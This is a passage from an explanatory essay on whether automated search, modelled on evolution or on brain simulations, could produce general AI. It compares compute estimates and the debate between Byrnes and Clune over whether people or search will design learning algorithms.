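A floor on performance is also little guide to how much the search can improve on it. Candidates that learn simple tasks would prove Shah wrong that the search would produce gibberish forever, but they might stop improving at about the level of ordinary networks. That would be a poor result, since the builder would be using over a million operations per second for each neuron to get what an engineer could have had with far fewer. So if the learning rule is roughly right, Kokotajlo's reply makes it more likely that the search gets started, but it leaves open whether the later stages would succeed.

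### Starting from published brain models

Helm-Burger gave Shah a different reply, arguing that neuroscientists have been measuring neurons and putting the results into simulations for decades. A builder could therefore start with a published model whose makers have already settled many of the open choices. *What more compute does for brain-like models* compares three kinds of these models.

The Blue Brain Project's model is the most detailed. *CoreNEURON*, a paper on the software that runs it, describes simulated cells divided into 200 to 800 compartments, with 20 types of membrane channel. Simulating each neuron takes about 20,000 equations on average. But no one had shown that the model could perform any task.

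Spiking simulators, such as Nengo and BindsNET, are much simpler. They can run more neurons for the same computation, but may omit a detail that matters. Numenta, a company that designs networks on principles taken from the cortex, is more selective about which details it keeps. It divides each artificial neuron into segments modelled on dendrites, the branches through which a real neuron receives input, and keeps most of the network inactive at any moment. The network can then learn new things without overwriting old ones, but Helm-Burger estimates that it may need ten times as many passes over the data before it does better than an ordinary network. Numenta's networks had done best on realistic tasks, but their success depends entirely on whether the company picked the right principles.

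Helm-Burger estimated what it would take to run half a human neocortex, the outer part of the brain, for 15 simulated years. His sums contain errors that change the comparison a good deal:

| Model | Helm-Burger's estimate | Corrected estimate | His confidence that it would work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Brain | 2.4 × 10^33 FLOP | 2.4 × 10^31 FLOP | about 95% |
| Spiking simulators | 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP | 3.7 × 10^27 FLOP | about 5% |
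| Numenta | between the two | between the two | about 5% |

For Blue Brain, Helm-Burger guessed that a benchmark covered a thousandth of a second of brain activity, but *CoreNEURON* gives a full second. For the spiking simulators, he made a division error that lowered the result about a hundredfold. Both calculations also use 1.3 billion neurons where he meant 13 billion. The corrected figures are still rough. They overstate the work the computers did by assuming that they ran at top speed throughout, but Helm-Burger also thought that the denser connections of human cortex could raise the Blue Brain figure almost a hundredfold.

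The extra detail leaves less computation for searching. With 10^35 FLOP, a builder could run about 4,000 candidates based on Blue Brain, or 27 million based on a spiking simulator. In the example with 20 choices, 4,000 runs are enough if the choices matter singly or in pairs, but not if they matter in groups of five. For groups of five, 27 million runs would be enough, though the spiking simulator would probably leave more choices to settle. A detailed model is therefore the better starting point only if its makers got nearly everything right.

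As a compromise, Helm-Burger also suggested that the builder look for parts that improve a simpler model among the hundreds of small models neuroscientists have published of particular circuits. Each open choice would then have a short list of plausible options, which is much easier to search than everything biology allows.

Shah, who predicted that all three kinds of model would fall short, had noted in an earlier exchange that Blue Brain seemed to be trying to model a mouse. He said that getting a mouse-level AI from twelve more orders of magnitude of compute would be consistent with what he already believed. Helm-Burger replied that only a few well-understood changes would be needed to turn the rodent model into a model of human cortex.

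Kokotajlo asked Helm-Burger to list the ways in which Blue Brain could fail and say how likely each was. Helm-Burger answered that he hadn't yet thought hard about failure modes, which makes his 95% hard to accept. He was about 97% confident that the model contains the brain's essential ingredients, so a 95% chance of success implies about a 98% chance that everything else goes right. That includes most of Shah's list, since a detailed model of cortical cells doesn't specify how to connect the inputs, what the hormones should do or how the brain should develop.

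The proposal also covers only the neocortex. Helm-Burger quotes Numenta's view that older parts of the brain create emotions such as desire and anger, so the builder would have to give the simulated cortex some other drive to act. To justify using half a brain, he cites children who recover close to normal function after surgeons remove a whole hemisphere. But those children keep the older structures that the remaining cortex depends on, and they grow up in a human body.

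More recent work gives Helm-Burger's confidence little support. Asimov Press reports that Fudan University researchers simulated all 86 billion neurons of a human brain in 2024, using 14,000 GPUs, but that no existing model contains all the components an emulation needs. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from human brain simulation* (May 2026) still put re-creating a small animal's brain function several years in the future. The lack of a working mouse brain simulation doesn't refute him, however. At Blue Brain's corrected compute per neuron, simulating one year of a mouse's brain activity would take about 8 × 10^27 FLOP, some 27,000 times GPT-3's training compute, so nobody has run the test that would show whether the detail is enough.

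Shah also asked why anyone would choose spiking networks if they take more computation than ordinary ones. Helm-Burger accepted that they probably need ten to a hundred times as much computation to train to similar results, though he expected them to need somewhat less data. He had proposed brain models only as a fallback in case ordinary networks stopped improving. He was "quite confident" that there are much better designs for general intelligence that people haven't discovered yet.

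## The view that people, not search, will design the learning algorithm

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, thinks a builder can ignore most of the brain, and that the part worth imitating is simple enough for people to design. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), he argues that engineers will write the learning algorithm of a brain-like AI themselves and use automated search only to tune it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities, which would almost certainly be transformative.

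Byrnes divides the brain into two systems, as does Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*. A learning subsystem, which includes the neocortex, learns nearly everything from experience. A steering subsystem, built by evolution, calculates the rewards that guide the learning. An AGI needs something that works on similar principles to the learning subsystem, but it doesn't need to regulate a heart rate or instinctively fear spiders. So Byrnes expects engineers to work out a learning algorithm, attach whatever reward function is easiest to write, and adjust it by trial and error. He thinks a search is unlikely to find both systems at once, tangled together in a way that the programmers don't understand.

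### What the comparison with evolution involves

When engineers train an AI to play Pac-Man, a learning algorithm repeatedly edits a game-playing algorithm so that it plays better. Evolution edited the brain in a similar way, by changing the genome. Byrnes calls the algorithm that does the editing "outer" and the one it edits "inner". (In ordinary training his outer algorithm is gradient descent, which is the inner loop of an architecture search.) He objects to the idea that AGI will arrive as the human brain did, which he defines by three conditions:

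1. **Outer and inner.** People write and run an outer algorithm, which searches automatically for an inner one.
2. **Outer as lead designer.** The outer algorithm does most of the real design work. People can look at the result and have no idea what it is doing or why it learns.
3. **Inner as the AGI.** The inner algorithm can answer a hard question without the outer one running. A person doesn't need to have descendants before replying.

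Byrnes thinks AGI could easily meet two of these conditions, but probably not all three. If people write the inner algorithm and a search only adjusts its learning rate or number of layers, the search isn't the lead designer. If the system has to keep learning as it works, as people do, the outer algorithm is part of the AGI.

Neuromorph clearly has an outer and an inner algorithm, and the winning brain would run without further selection. Its lead designer is less clear. The scan supplies much of the wiring, so evolution and the scanned person's life would deserve some of the credit, and engineers would have designed very little of the brain.

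Byrnes prefers a comparison in which the genome corresponds to computer code:

| In people | In AI |
|---|---|
| The genome | The code for training and running the agent |
| Learning during a lifetime | Training the agent |
| How an adult thinks and acts | The trained agent |

The table has no row for evolution, because engineers have taken its place. A commenter suggested adding one that pairs genomes evolving over millions of generations with code libraries evolving over thousands of days, as better code replaces worse. The whole software industry would then count as a kind of search, though people make most of the changes deliberately.

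### How engineers have worked before

Byrnes begins with how engineers have imitated nature. People who wanted machines with flapping wings studied how animals fly and how air behaves, then built prototypes, tested them and fixed what went wrong. They didn't simulate many generations of designs and keep the best, and neither did the Wright brothers or the first builders of robots. Researchers in artificial photosynthesis use automated search only for narrow questions, such as which molecule to put in a particular spot.

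A commenter replied that machine learning is unlike these fields because it already relies on enormous automated searches. Trained networks have improved greatly with little change in the algorithms that train them. Byrnes granted that precedents are limited evidence, and that roboticists probably wouldn't think of evolving a wing even if that were the best method, whereas machine learning researchers would think of using evolutionary search. This weakens the precedent considerably, since engineers may have designed things by hand partly out of habit.

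Byrnes's other, more closely related precedent is that people invented all the well-known learning algorithms. These include convolutional networks, which recognise images, and temporal-difference learning, which improves a prediction of future reward by comparing it with later predictions. As of 2021, he knew of none that had come from an automated search over algorithms.

GPT-3 complicates this view because it can often do a new task after seeing a few examples in its prompt, an ability that gradient descent produced and no programmer designed. Byrnes doesn't think this is the right kind of learning for an AGI. GPT-3's weights stay fixed while it reads, and he doubts that it could keep building new ideas on earlier ones indefinitely without changing those weights. The commenter suspected that Byrnes was in effect defining a learning algorithm as one that people understand, which would make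 it unsurprising that people designed them all.

### What automated design is good for

Byrnes argues that search is good for setting weights but less suited to finding learning algorithms, because automated design works best for algorithms that take little computation to run and are very complicated. A computer can run an image classifier thousands of times a second, which gives the search plenty of feedback, and nobody could write down everything about the shapes and colours of trucks that the classifier must encode. A learning algorithm, by contrast, may take weeks on a supercomputer to run once, and it works by fairly simple principles, such as that things seen before are likely to be seen again.

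The point about cost is hard to dispute, but simplicity doesn't clearly favour people over search. Kokotajlo also thinks the recipe for a brain is short, and he takes this as a reason to expect a search to find it. A short recipe can also be hard for people to find. Byrnes notes that nobody had invented the transformer, the network design behind GPT-3, in 2015. He thinks AGI doesn't exist yet for the same reason, because nobody has invented its learning algorithm, but he doesn't say how long that will take.

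### How long each trial would take

The amount of designing a search can do depends on how many trials it gets. Byrnes considers five ways in which an AI could come to understand the world:

| Where the AI's knowledge comes from | Byrnes's view |
|---|---|
| It goes on learning while in use, with the outer algorithm running | Likely, but the inner algorithm isn't the AGI by itself |
| Each new version starts from nothing and learns for itself | Trials take too long for a search to be the lead designer |
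| Each new version inherits what earlier ones learned | People have to design the store that holds the knowledge |
| People write the starting knowledge | People have to design the store here too |
| The search supplies both starting knowledge and a way to extend it | Possible, but difficult to train |

In human evolution, each newborn starts learning from nothing, and so would each simulated brain in Neuromorph. Since people need years to develop a common-sense picture of the world, Byrnes expects a barely working AGI to need at least weeks or months of real time. He can't imagine programmers waiting decades while an outer algorithm edits the design one slow step at a time. They would instead inspect each result, guess what had gone wrong and test the guess on a small scale. He thinks such a slow search would gain only dozens of bits of information (one bit answers a yes-or-no question),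 which is enough to tune a few settings. By comparison, AlphaStar's training drew on many gigabytes.

The figure of "dozens" seems to assume that the search tests few candidates at once. Picking the best of 1,000 candidates can yield about ten bits, because ten yes-or-no questions can single out one in 1,000. If each generation takes a month and descends from a single winner, ten years of selection yields at most about 1,200 bits. Neuromorph's 100,000 generations of 100,000 brains, also with a single winner each, would yield at most about 1.7 million bits, or 200 kilobytes.

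In the comments, Byrnes guesses that laying out the cortex's regions, with the right connections and settings for each, takes hundreds or low thousands of bits of information. A search with many computers could in principle supply that much even if each trial were slow, but in practice it would get fewer useful bits because luck affects the scores. Designing the learning rule from scratch would take still more information, and nobody in the discussion estimated how much. Neuromorph gets its large total only because its imaginary computers are so fast.

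One commenter proposed saving time by letting the search copy parts of a trained network into the next generation. Byrnes replied that if nobody knows which parts hold knowledge and which parts do the learning, the search could easily alter one while trying to improve the other. He admitted it was hard to know how serious this problem would be.

Byrnes considers his argument weakest in the case where the search supplies both knowledge and a way to extend it. If an AI has to read a biology textbook and answer questions, it can succeed by learning from the book or by already knowing biology. The more it knows at the start, the less its training rewards learning. Evolution avoided this problem because the genome is too small to hold much knowledge. This approach also duplicates some work, because the outer algorithm must build an understanding of the world and then produce an inner algorithm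 that can do the same by different means. Byrnes expects engineers to skip the inner algorithm and keep running the outer one.

Shah, who also joined the discussion, thought an AGI might not need to edit its own weights. It could write what it learned to an external memory, and a separate round of training could update the weights every few days. Byrnes doubted that notes could replace knowledge organised so that the right piece comes to mind at the right moment. Researchers have since tried to improve on plain notes. *Learning to Continually Learn via Meta-learning Agentic Memory Designs* (2026) describes a search over memory designs for AI agents whose underlying models keep nothing between sessions.

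### The cost of running a black box

Byrnes thinks that even if a search succeeded, its result would run slowly. Two networks with the same architecture make a computer carry out almost the same basic operations, only with different numbers, whatever the networks have learned. By contrast, ordinary programs for sorting a list and for splitting a signal into frequencies use the chip in quite different ways, each suited to its job.

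If a learning algorithm needs a memory, a search over networks that mostly multiply matrices will have to build one out of matrix multiplications, even though the chip has a far faster memory built in. Programmers who understood the algorithm would use the chip's memory. Byrnes thinks this could make their version faster by orders of magnitude, especially if intelligence needs several modules that do different kinds of calculation.

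A commenter estimated the penalty at much less than tenfold for nearly any algorithm that people care about, if the builders choose an architecture suited to their hardware. Byrnes replied that an older type of recurrent network could do tree search, in which a program explores possible moves and their consequences, only very awkwardly. He acknowledged that nobody would now choose such a network, but said that people would come up with the better designs, as they had before. Neither gave a measurement. Whoever is right, Neuromorph would need a lot of computing power unless the builders also let the search simplify its detailed neurons.

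### Clune's case for searching for everything

Two years before Byrnes's post, Jeff Clune's *AI-GAs* (2019) argued for automating as much of the design as possible. Clune calls the usual way of doing AI research the manual approach, in which researchers discover the building blocks of intelligence one at a time and somebody eventually has to fit them together. His very partial list has more than fifty possible blocks. Combining them is difficult because a version of one block may work well with some of the others and badly with the rest. The successful attempts he cites combined roughly six to thirteen blocks. Combining hundreds might take something like the Apollo programme, but research culture mostly rewards small teams that publish a few papers a year.

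An AI-generating algorithm, or AI-GA, would search for architectures, learning algorithms and training environments, and so produce general AI from a simple start. It doesn't have to be evolutionary, since gradient-based methods can also drive the search. Clune gives two main reasons to expect it to work. The first is that Darwinian evolution produced human minds, which makes this the only approach known to be able to produce general intelligence. The second is that learned systems have repeatedly replaced hand-made ones. In computer vision, people first tried to program everything, then designed features such as edge detectors and let a computer learn how to combine them. From about 2012 they let it learn the whole system, which worked better.

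Evolution is good evidence that some search can produce intelligence, but it used what Clune calls unfathomable amounts of computation. He leaves open whether anyone can find a shortcut that captures what made it succeed. Byrnes draws a different lesson from computer vision than Clune does. In each of its successes, people wrote a learning algorithm and the computer learned details of the world, such as what a tyre looks like. Byrnes sees this as a reason to stop writing down facts about the world by hand, but not to stop writing learning algorithms. His reading fits the vision example better. Clune could point to architectures found by search that held image recognition records in 2019, but people had supplied their parts and the method of training.

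Clune's own work on learning algorithms borrows an idea from the brain called neuromodulation, in which one neuron's output changes how fast other connections learn. A network can use this to switch off learning in the parts that hold old skills while it acquires a new one. Clune and colleagues gave networks this ability and used an outer loop to train them to use it. One of their methods limited forgetting across 600 tasks learned in sequence. Byrnes would presumably call this tuning, because people chose neuromodulation in advance, but Clune expects such ingredients to eventually be chosen by search too.

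Clune thinks environments are the hardest part. An AI that plays against copies of itself can become superb at Go, but playing Go will never teach it to drive or write poetry. It is also unclear how to score an environment. Selecting directly for intelligence would be like giving bacteria IQ tests, which they would all fail equally. Neuromorph also faces the problem of finding good environments, since its simulated brains need a year of experiences worth learning from.

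Clune thought an AI-GA was more likely than the manual approach to reach general AI first, though he was very uncertain. He expected the manual approach to produce better and more useful systems in the near to middle term.

### Whether evolved learning rules count

One commenter called Byrnes's post "pretty strawmanish" and complained that it ignored Clune's programme and much other research. The examples included AutoML-Zero, which evolved learning programs from basic mathematical operations, and population-based training, which copies and alters the better agents in a group as they train and helped to produce AlphaStar. The commenter also cited a 2021 search by Co-Reyes and colleagues that arrived at temporal-difference learning, apparently the kind of discovery that Byrnes said had never happened.

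Byrnes replied that outer-loop searches are slow, so they can't supply enough information to do most of the design. To run the best algorithm from the Co-Reyes search, he would first have to write probably thousands of lines of code based on what people know about learning from rewards. He would then add the only part the search had found, a formula for the error that the network should reduce, which by his calculation contains at most 104 bits. The researchers could also explain why the formula was sensible. They had deliberately made their search space large enough to include known algorithms, so he wasn't surprised that it contained temporal-difference learning.

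Counting bits works well as an answer about the Co-Reyes search, but it is a poor general test of who did the designing. There are about 2 × 10^31 possible strings of 104 bits, far too many for anyone to try one by one. If the missing piece of an AGI were that short and nobody knew it, a search that found it would deserve a lot of the credit, however much ordinary code surrounded it. Byrnes partly allows for this, saying that we might be just a few more outer-loop searches away from AGI, although he doubts it. He rejects the idea that people could end up with an AGI and have no idea that, for example, it learns from rewards and plans by tree search.

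### What builders could do and what they will choose

Much of the dispute is about what builders will choose to do. The history of flying machines, the impatience of programmers and the slowness of a black box are reasons to expect that engineers will prefer to design the algorithm themselves, even if a search would eventually work. Byrnes imagines one team that searches for the algorithm and another that designs it by hand, and he expects the design team to have the advantage. He acknowledges that the search team would win if people weren't clever enough to design the algorithm. Clune's argument that small teams can start work on AI-GAs straight away is also about what builders will choose.

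Their main disagreement about feasibility is whether a search that starts from very little can produce the learning algorithm itself. The most important issues are how much information slow trials provide and how to reward an AI for learning when it already knows the answer. One commenter took slow progress in this area as evidence against the approach, and thought it might raise the computation needed from about 10^28 operations to 10^33, which is still within the 10^35 FLOP that Kokotajlo allowed.

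There may be little disagreement about a search with a more modest aim. One commenter expected automated training to determine most of the structure within a brain-like network's modules. Byrnes answered that they might agree about the plausibility of a brute-force search over how the regions connect, "except for the terminology". He would still call people the designers, because they would have written the learning rule and would understand the main story of how the system learned. That difference in terminology doesn't affect whether such a search could produce transformative AI.

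Since 2021 a third candidate for lead designer has appeared, in the form of AI systems that do engineering work. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), which Clune co-wrote, describes coding agents that rewrite their own code, with an archive of earlier versions from which the system picks parents. *Hyperagents* (2026) points out that people had fixed the mechanism that told those agents how to improve, and makes the corresponding part of its own system editable. Clune, in *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, now treats AI-generating algorithms and self-improving AI as the same thing. He co-founded a company to build it, Recursive Superintelligence, which according to The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million* considers this the fastest path to superintelligence. In July 2026 he put the chance of self-improving AI at about 10% within two years and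 50% within five, as Schlak (2026) reports in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*

Neither side of the 2021 argument quite anticipated an AI that reads code, guesses what is wrong with it and tests a fix. Such an AI uses what Byrnes calls the usual engineering approach, but he expected people to be the engineers. The Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) reports that by September 2026 Anthropic's model Claude was leading 26% of the company's model research and development under human supervision. In May 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had noted that AI systems had not yet produced a paradigm shift like the transformer, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*. The computer scientist Zitong Yang told Schlak that people were still deciding which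 part of the code an AI should improve.

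## How much computation the search would need

Evolution is the only search known to have produced general intelligence, so forecasters use it to estimate how much computation an artificial search would need. They add up the computation that animals' brains did while intelligence evolved, then estimate how much of it a builder could leave out.

### Counting the computation in evolution

In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) estimated the computation by counting neurons, because most of it would go into running each candidate's brain. A builder can ignore much of the rest of evolution. For example, the chemistry that powers a cell took a great deal of natural selection, but computers run on electricity.

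About 10^19 insects are alive at any time. If each had as many neurons as a fruit fly, around 10^5, there would be 10^24 insect neurons. This estimate is deliberately high, since most small insects may have only a few thousand neurons. Shulman and Bostrom then multiply by ten to allow for all other animals, which gives 10^25. Humans hardly affect the count, because before farming there were fewer than 10 million people, who together had less than a ten-millionth of the total.

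To replay a billion years of this in one year, a computer would have to run a billion times faster than life. For every FLOP/s that one neuron needs, the computer would need 10^25 × 10^9 = 10^34 FLOP/s. Multiplying by the roughly 3 × 10^7 seconds in a year gives the totals in the last column.

| How the computer models a neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | Speed needed for a one-year run | Total computation |
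|---|---|---|---|
| As part of a simplified group | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 FLOP/s | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^42 FLOP |
| Very simple single neuron | 1,000 | 10^37 FLOP/s | 3 × 10^44 FLOP |
| Hodgkin–Huxley | 1.2 million | 10^40 FLOP/s | 4 × 10^47 FLOP |
| Many compartments per neuron | 10^9 to 10^10 | 10^43 to 10^44 FLOP/s | 4 × 10^50 to 4 × 10^51 FLOP |

Shulman and Bostrom put the required computing speed at 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s. The upper figure agrees with their inputs, but the lower one seems to be a thousand times too low. A speed of 10^31 would be enough only if simulating a neuron took just one operation every 17 minutes. The fastest supercomputer of the time ran at 10^16 FLOP/s, and ordinary computers were becoming ten times faster about every 6.7 years. At that rate, it would take a century to reach 10^31 FLOP/s and about 120 years to reach 10^34.

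A ten-year run would need a tenth of the speed but the same total. Cotra's evolution anchor is a total, which Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, break down as follows:

10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s each × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 FLOP.

The 10^4 FLOP/s is roughly what Cotra assumes for a nematode, a tiny worm. A billion years is about 3 × 10^16 seconds, so without rounding the total would be 3 × 10^41 FLOP, the same as the lowest figure in the table. The agreement is partly luck, because differences in the inputs cancel out. A well-studied nematode has 302 neurons, so Cotra's inputs imply about 33 FLOP/s per neuron. Shulman and Bostrom's lowest figure is based on about 30 times as many neurons, with a thirtieth as much computation for each.

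Cotra gave the evolution anchor a 10% weight in the forecast and treated it as a soft upper limit, reasoning that human engineers should be at least as efficient as natural selection. But the anchor assumes very little computation per neuron. A common estimate for the human brain, from a 2020 report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, is 10^15 FLOP/s, or about 10^4 FLOP/s per neuron. If every neuron in Shulman and Bostrom's count needed that much, the total would be 3 × 10^45 FLOP.

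### What a builder could leave out

Natural selection favours animals that reproduce, and intelligence doesn't always help them do so enough to make up for the energy and long childhood that a big brain needs. Shulman and Bostrom add that a lot of selection goes into things like the contest between immune systems and parasites. A species can also get stuck with a design that no small change improves. An engineer who noticed this could change the search settings or provide a series of tests that gradually get harder.

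To see how much computation direct selection for intelligence might save, suppose a breeder lets only the most intelligent tenth of a population reproduce, while under natural selection only the tenth with the highest overall fitness reproduces. If fitness has a correlation of 0.1 with intelligence, then according to the standard theory of selection, average intelligence will rise ten times as fast under the breeder, so direct selection saves one order of magnitude. With a correlation of 0.01, it saves two.

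Kokotajlo's thought experiment *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* includes a project called Crystal Nights, which would replay evolution. It would simulate a planet-sized world with realistic physics, filled with primitive creatures that have many kinds of bodies and minds. Each creature's genome would be a library of code, and parents could exchange pieces of it when they reproduce. The simulation would cover up to a billion years. By Cotra's estimate, this would take 10^41 FLOP, but the thought experiment provides only 10^35, so the search would have to be a million times more efficient than evolution.

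He proposes starting with large-brained land animals, which he thinks could plausibly reduce the computation by at least one or two orders of magnitude. The reduction might be larger if the builders could start with something like the last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees, from about 6 million years ago. Simulating 10 million individuals at a time, each with a human-sized brain, would then take about 2 × 10^36 FLOP. That is 50,000 times less than Cotra's total, mainly because it leaves out the worms. But nobody knows how to write a program equivalent to that ancestor.

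Kokotajlo also suggests reducing the computation by changing the rules of the simulated world. Large brains could use no extra energy, and creatures could come back to life after dying or pass on parts of their trained brains to their offspring. The builders could stop wasteful contests, such as competition for bigger antlers. They could also scatter monoliths that dispense food to any creature that solves a reasoning puzzle. He compares this to dog breeding, which changed dogs much faster than wolves evolve in the wild. The comparison suggests that evolution can be sped up, but breeders worked largely with variation that wolves already had, while a search that begins with primitive creatures has to produce new abilities.

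He also suggests a higher mutation rate, which may benefit a species even when it harms most individuals. But if the rate is too high, the search would lose good designs faster than it could improve them. If newborns have one seriously harmful mutation on average, about 37% have none. With an average of five, the share falls to 0.7%, and with ten it is about 1 in 22,000.

Shorter tests could save more computation than any of these. Replacing a one-year life with a one-hour test would save almost four orders of magnitude, provided that an hour was enough to show which candidates were worth keeping. But the savings partly conflict, so multiplying them all together would overstate the total. For example, large-brained animals have long childhoods, which makes short tests less informative for them.

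Shulman and Bostrom found no good basis for estimating the total reduction in computation, and said it could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. The table shows how much computation would remain in each case.

| Starting total | After saving 5 orders | After saving 10 | After saving 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^41 FLOP (Cotra) | 10^36 | 10^31 | 10^16 |
| 4 × 10^47 FLOP (Hodgkin–Huxley neurons) | 4 × 10^42 | 4 × 10^37 | 4 × 10^22 |
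| 4 × 10^51 FLOP (most detailed neurons) | 4 × 10^46 | 4 × 10^41 | 4 × 10^26 |

A saving of 25 orders of magnitude isn't believable from Cotra's starting point of 10^41 FLOP. It would leave 10^16 FLOP, which a modern AI chip can do in about ten seconds, so hobbyists would presumably have evolved a general intelligence by now. If the search simulates the most detailed neurons instead, the same saving leaves a total comparable to a large training run in 2026. Kokotajlo needs to save six orders of magnitude from Cotra's figure, which seems possible if several of his ideas work. Someone with 10^27 FLOP would need to save fourteen.

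### Bodies and worlds

These totals cover only brains. In *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, Sempere (2022) is willing to accept Cotra's estimate of brain computation but doubts that simulating the neurons would be enough to simulate evolution. Animals evolved in a world that responded to their actions, and a computer would have to simulate that world too. Ahuja and Schmidt summarise a similar objection from Jennifer Lin, who says that replaying evolution needs a complex environment, a range of possible brain designs as wide as the one evolution drew on, and bodies to connect the brains to the environment. She thinks the environment could take up a significant share of the computation, though she doesn't expect it to delay progress.

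Ahuja and Schmidt work out two figures using examples from Sempere. The recommended hardware for the video game Minecraft can do about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s, so running the game for a billion years would take 5 × 10^27 FLOP. A supercomputer that simulates the Earth's atmosphere would take 4 × 10^29 FLOP over the same period. Both are negligible compared with 10^41 FLOP.

But the Minecraft figure is for one computer simulating the whole planet, and Cotra assumes 10^21 animals. If each animal needed a separate Minecraft-quality world, the total would be 5 × 10^48 FLOP, about 50 million times the computation for the brains. Animals can share a world, though, and the computer can simulate empty places in less detail. If the environment got as much computation as the brains in Cotra's estimate, 10^25 FLOP/s, each square metre of the Earth's surface would get about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s on average. Whether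 this is enough depends on how much detail the animals need. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours looking for a way to estimate the minimum, without much success.

Simulating the environment adds relatively little computation when the search is over large brains. A Minecraft-quality world takes 50 million times as much computation as a nematode's brain, but 1/2,000 as much as a human brain at 10^15 FLOP/s. With Neuromorph's Hodgkin–Huxley neurons, even a world a thousand times more demanding would add less than 1% to the computation. So the objection is serious for a replay that starts with worms but fairly minor for Neuromorph, although a very accurate simulation of the body could still take a lot of computation.

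*Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, by the blogger Meandering Moose, goes much further, arguing that a true upper limit should include simulating molecules, since DNA is what changes in evolution. In Ahuja and Schmidt's reconstruction, the estimate assumes one FLOP per second for each atom in 10 billion people, then multiplies by a million to cover other living things and the environment. Over a billion years this comes to 10^60 FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt point out that one FLOP per second is almost certainly far too little to simulate an atom, and that the factor of a million is unexplained. But a search for intelligence probably wouldn't need to simulate most of those atoms.

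The forecaster Ege Erdil estimated the limit on evolution's computation from energy. Erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, so the energy that the Earth receives from the Sun limits how much computation could have happened here. Erdil allowed for the inefficiency of real physical systems and for the energy that had nothing to do with evolution, and arrived at about 10^45 FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt instead got 6 × 10^40 FLOP using the efficiency of a human brain and 2 × 10^40 FLOP using that of a human body, both close to Cotra's figure. But simulating a natural process can take far more energy than the process itself, so we can't tell from these figures how much computation a virtual world would need.

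Shulman and Bostrom doubt that copying nature closely is desirable. They think a builder would do better with an artificial environment that rewards abstract reasoning and general problem-solving more than fast reflexes. They also consider letting simulated creatures control robots in the real world, which would remove the need to simulate physics. But robots move in real time, so important stages of evolution might take millions of years.

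### Whether evolution was lucky

Shulman and Bostrom concluded that directly replaying evolution was far out of reach, and doubted that shortcuts would save enough computation. Evolution might still be indirect grounds for optimism. It produced intelligence without foresight, so perhaps designs for intelligence are fairly easy to find, and human engineers with better methods will find one too. This argument works only if evolution didn't need extraordinary luck.

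Our own existence doesn't tell us whether evolution needed unusual luck to produce intelligence. Suppose that intelligence evolves on only one in a trillion planets with life. The inhabitants of that planet will see that evolution succeeded, just as they would if it succeeded almost everywhere. This is an observation selection effect, because nobody is around to observe the failures. Shulman, in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, compares intelligence with sonar. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, we probably wouldn't see it on Earth, so the existence of bats is good evidence that it isn't. We can't reason about intelligence this way, because we could only have found ourselves on a planet that has it.

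If only one planet in a million got from the first neurons to general intelligence, a faithful replay would need about a million attempts, which would raise Cotra's estimate of 10^41 FLOP to 10^47.

Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. Under the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in some reference class, such as everyone in an evolved civilisation. Under the self-indication assumption, because you exist, you should also favour theories on which many observers exist over theories on which few do.

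Shulman and Bostrom explain the difference with a coin toss. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people in rooms 1 to 10 if it lands heads, or a thousand people in rooms 1 to 1,000 if it lands tails. You know this and then learn that you are in room 7. On the self-sampling assumption, you start out thinking heads and tails are equally likely. Your chance of being in one of the first ten rooms is 100% after heads and only 1% after tails, so learning your room number makes heads 100 times as likely as tails. On the self-indication assumption, you start out thinking tails is 100 times as likely as heads, because it creates 100 times as many people. Learning your room number exactly cancels this out, so you end up at 50% for each.

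Suppose you give equal probability to two theories, that intelligence evolves on one in ten planets with life and that it evolves on one in ten million. If the reference class is evolved civilisations, the self-sampling assumption leaves each theory at 50%, because under either one every civilisation finds that intelligence evolved on its own planet. The self-indication assumption makes the first theory a million times as likely as the second, because the first predicts a million times as many civilisations like ours.

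So on the self-indication assumption, intelligence is almost certainly not extremely hard to evolve, and evolutionary search looks more promising. Intelligence can't be too easy to evolve either, because we appeared late in the Earth's history and see no aliens. But the assumption makes extreme difficulty very unlikely before we consider any fossil evidence, and it can outweigh almost any evidence to the contrary. It also implies that if you give any probability at all to a world with infinitely many observers like you, you should be certain that you live in one. It would be unwise to base an engineering forecast on such an assumption.

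### What crows and octopuses add

Under the self-sampling assumption, we have to look at the evidence, and some of the best comes from other animals. The selection effect guarantees that we will find each step towards intelligence among our own ancestors, but not that we will find the same abilities in other lineages.

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved good memories, visual communication and the use of tools. Crows and ravens, whose line separated from ours about 300 million years ago, evolved similar abilities. Without any training, a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Since these abilities evolved several times, evolving a crow's intelligence from a simple nervous system probably didn't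 take extraordinary luck.

Shulman lists three explanations that remain. Human intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve from a simple nervous system. There may be a very difficult step between crows or chimpanzees and humans. Or the wormlike ancestor may have had an unusually good nervous system design that happened to work well when it got bigger, in which case octopuses and crows both benefited from the same luck. Eyes are a precedent for this third explanation. They evolved in many groups of animals with very different anatomy, but all use proteins already present in a common ancestor.

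We can't assume that octopus intelligence is a kind that could develop to a human level. Chess programs, for example, beat people at chess, but nobody can extend them into general intelligence. That no other living species has reached a human level is only weak evidence that the last step is hard, because the first species to get there may stop others from following. Humans occupied that niche, and all other hominins are extinct.

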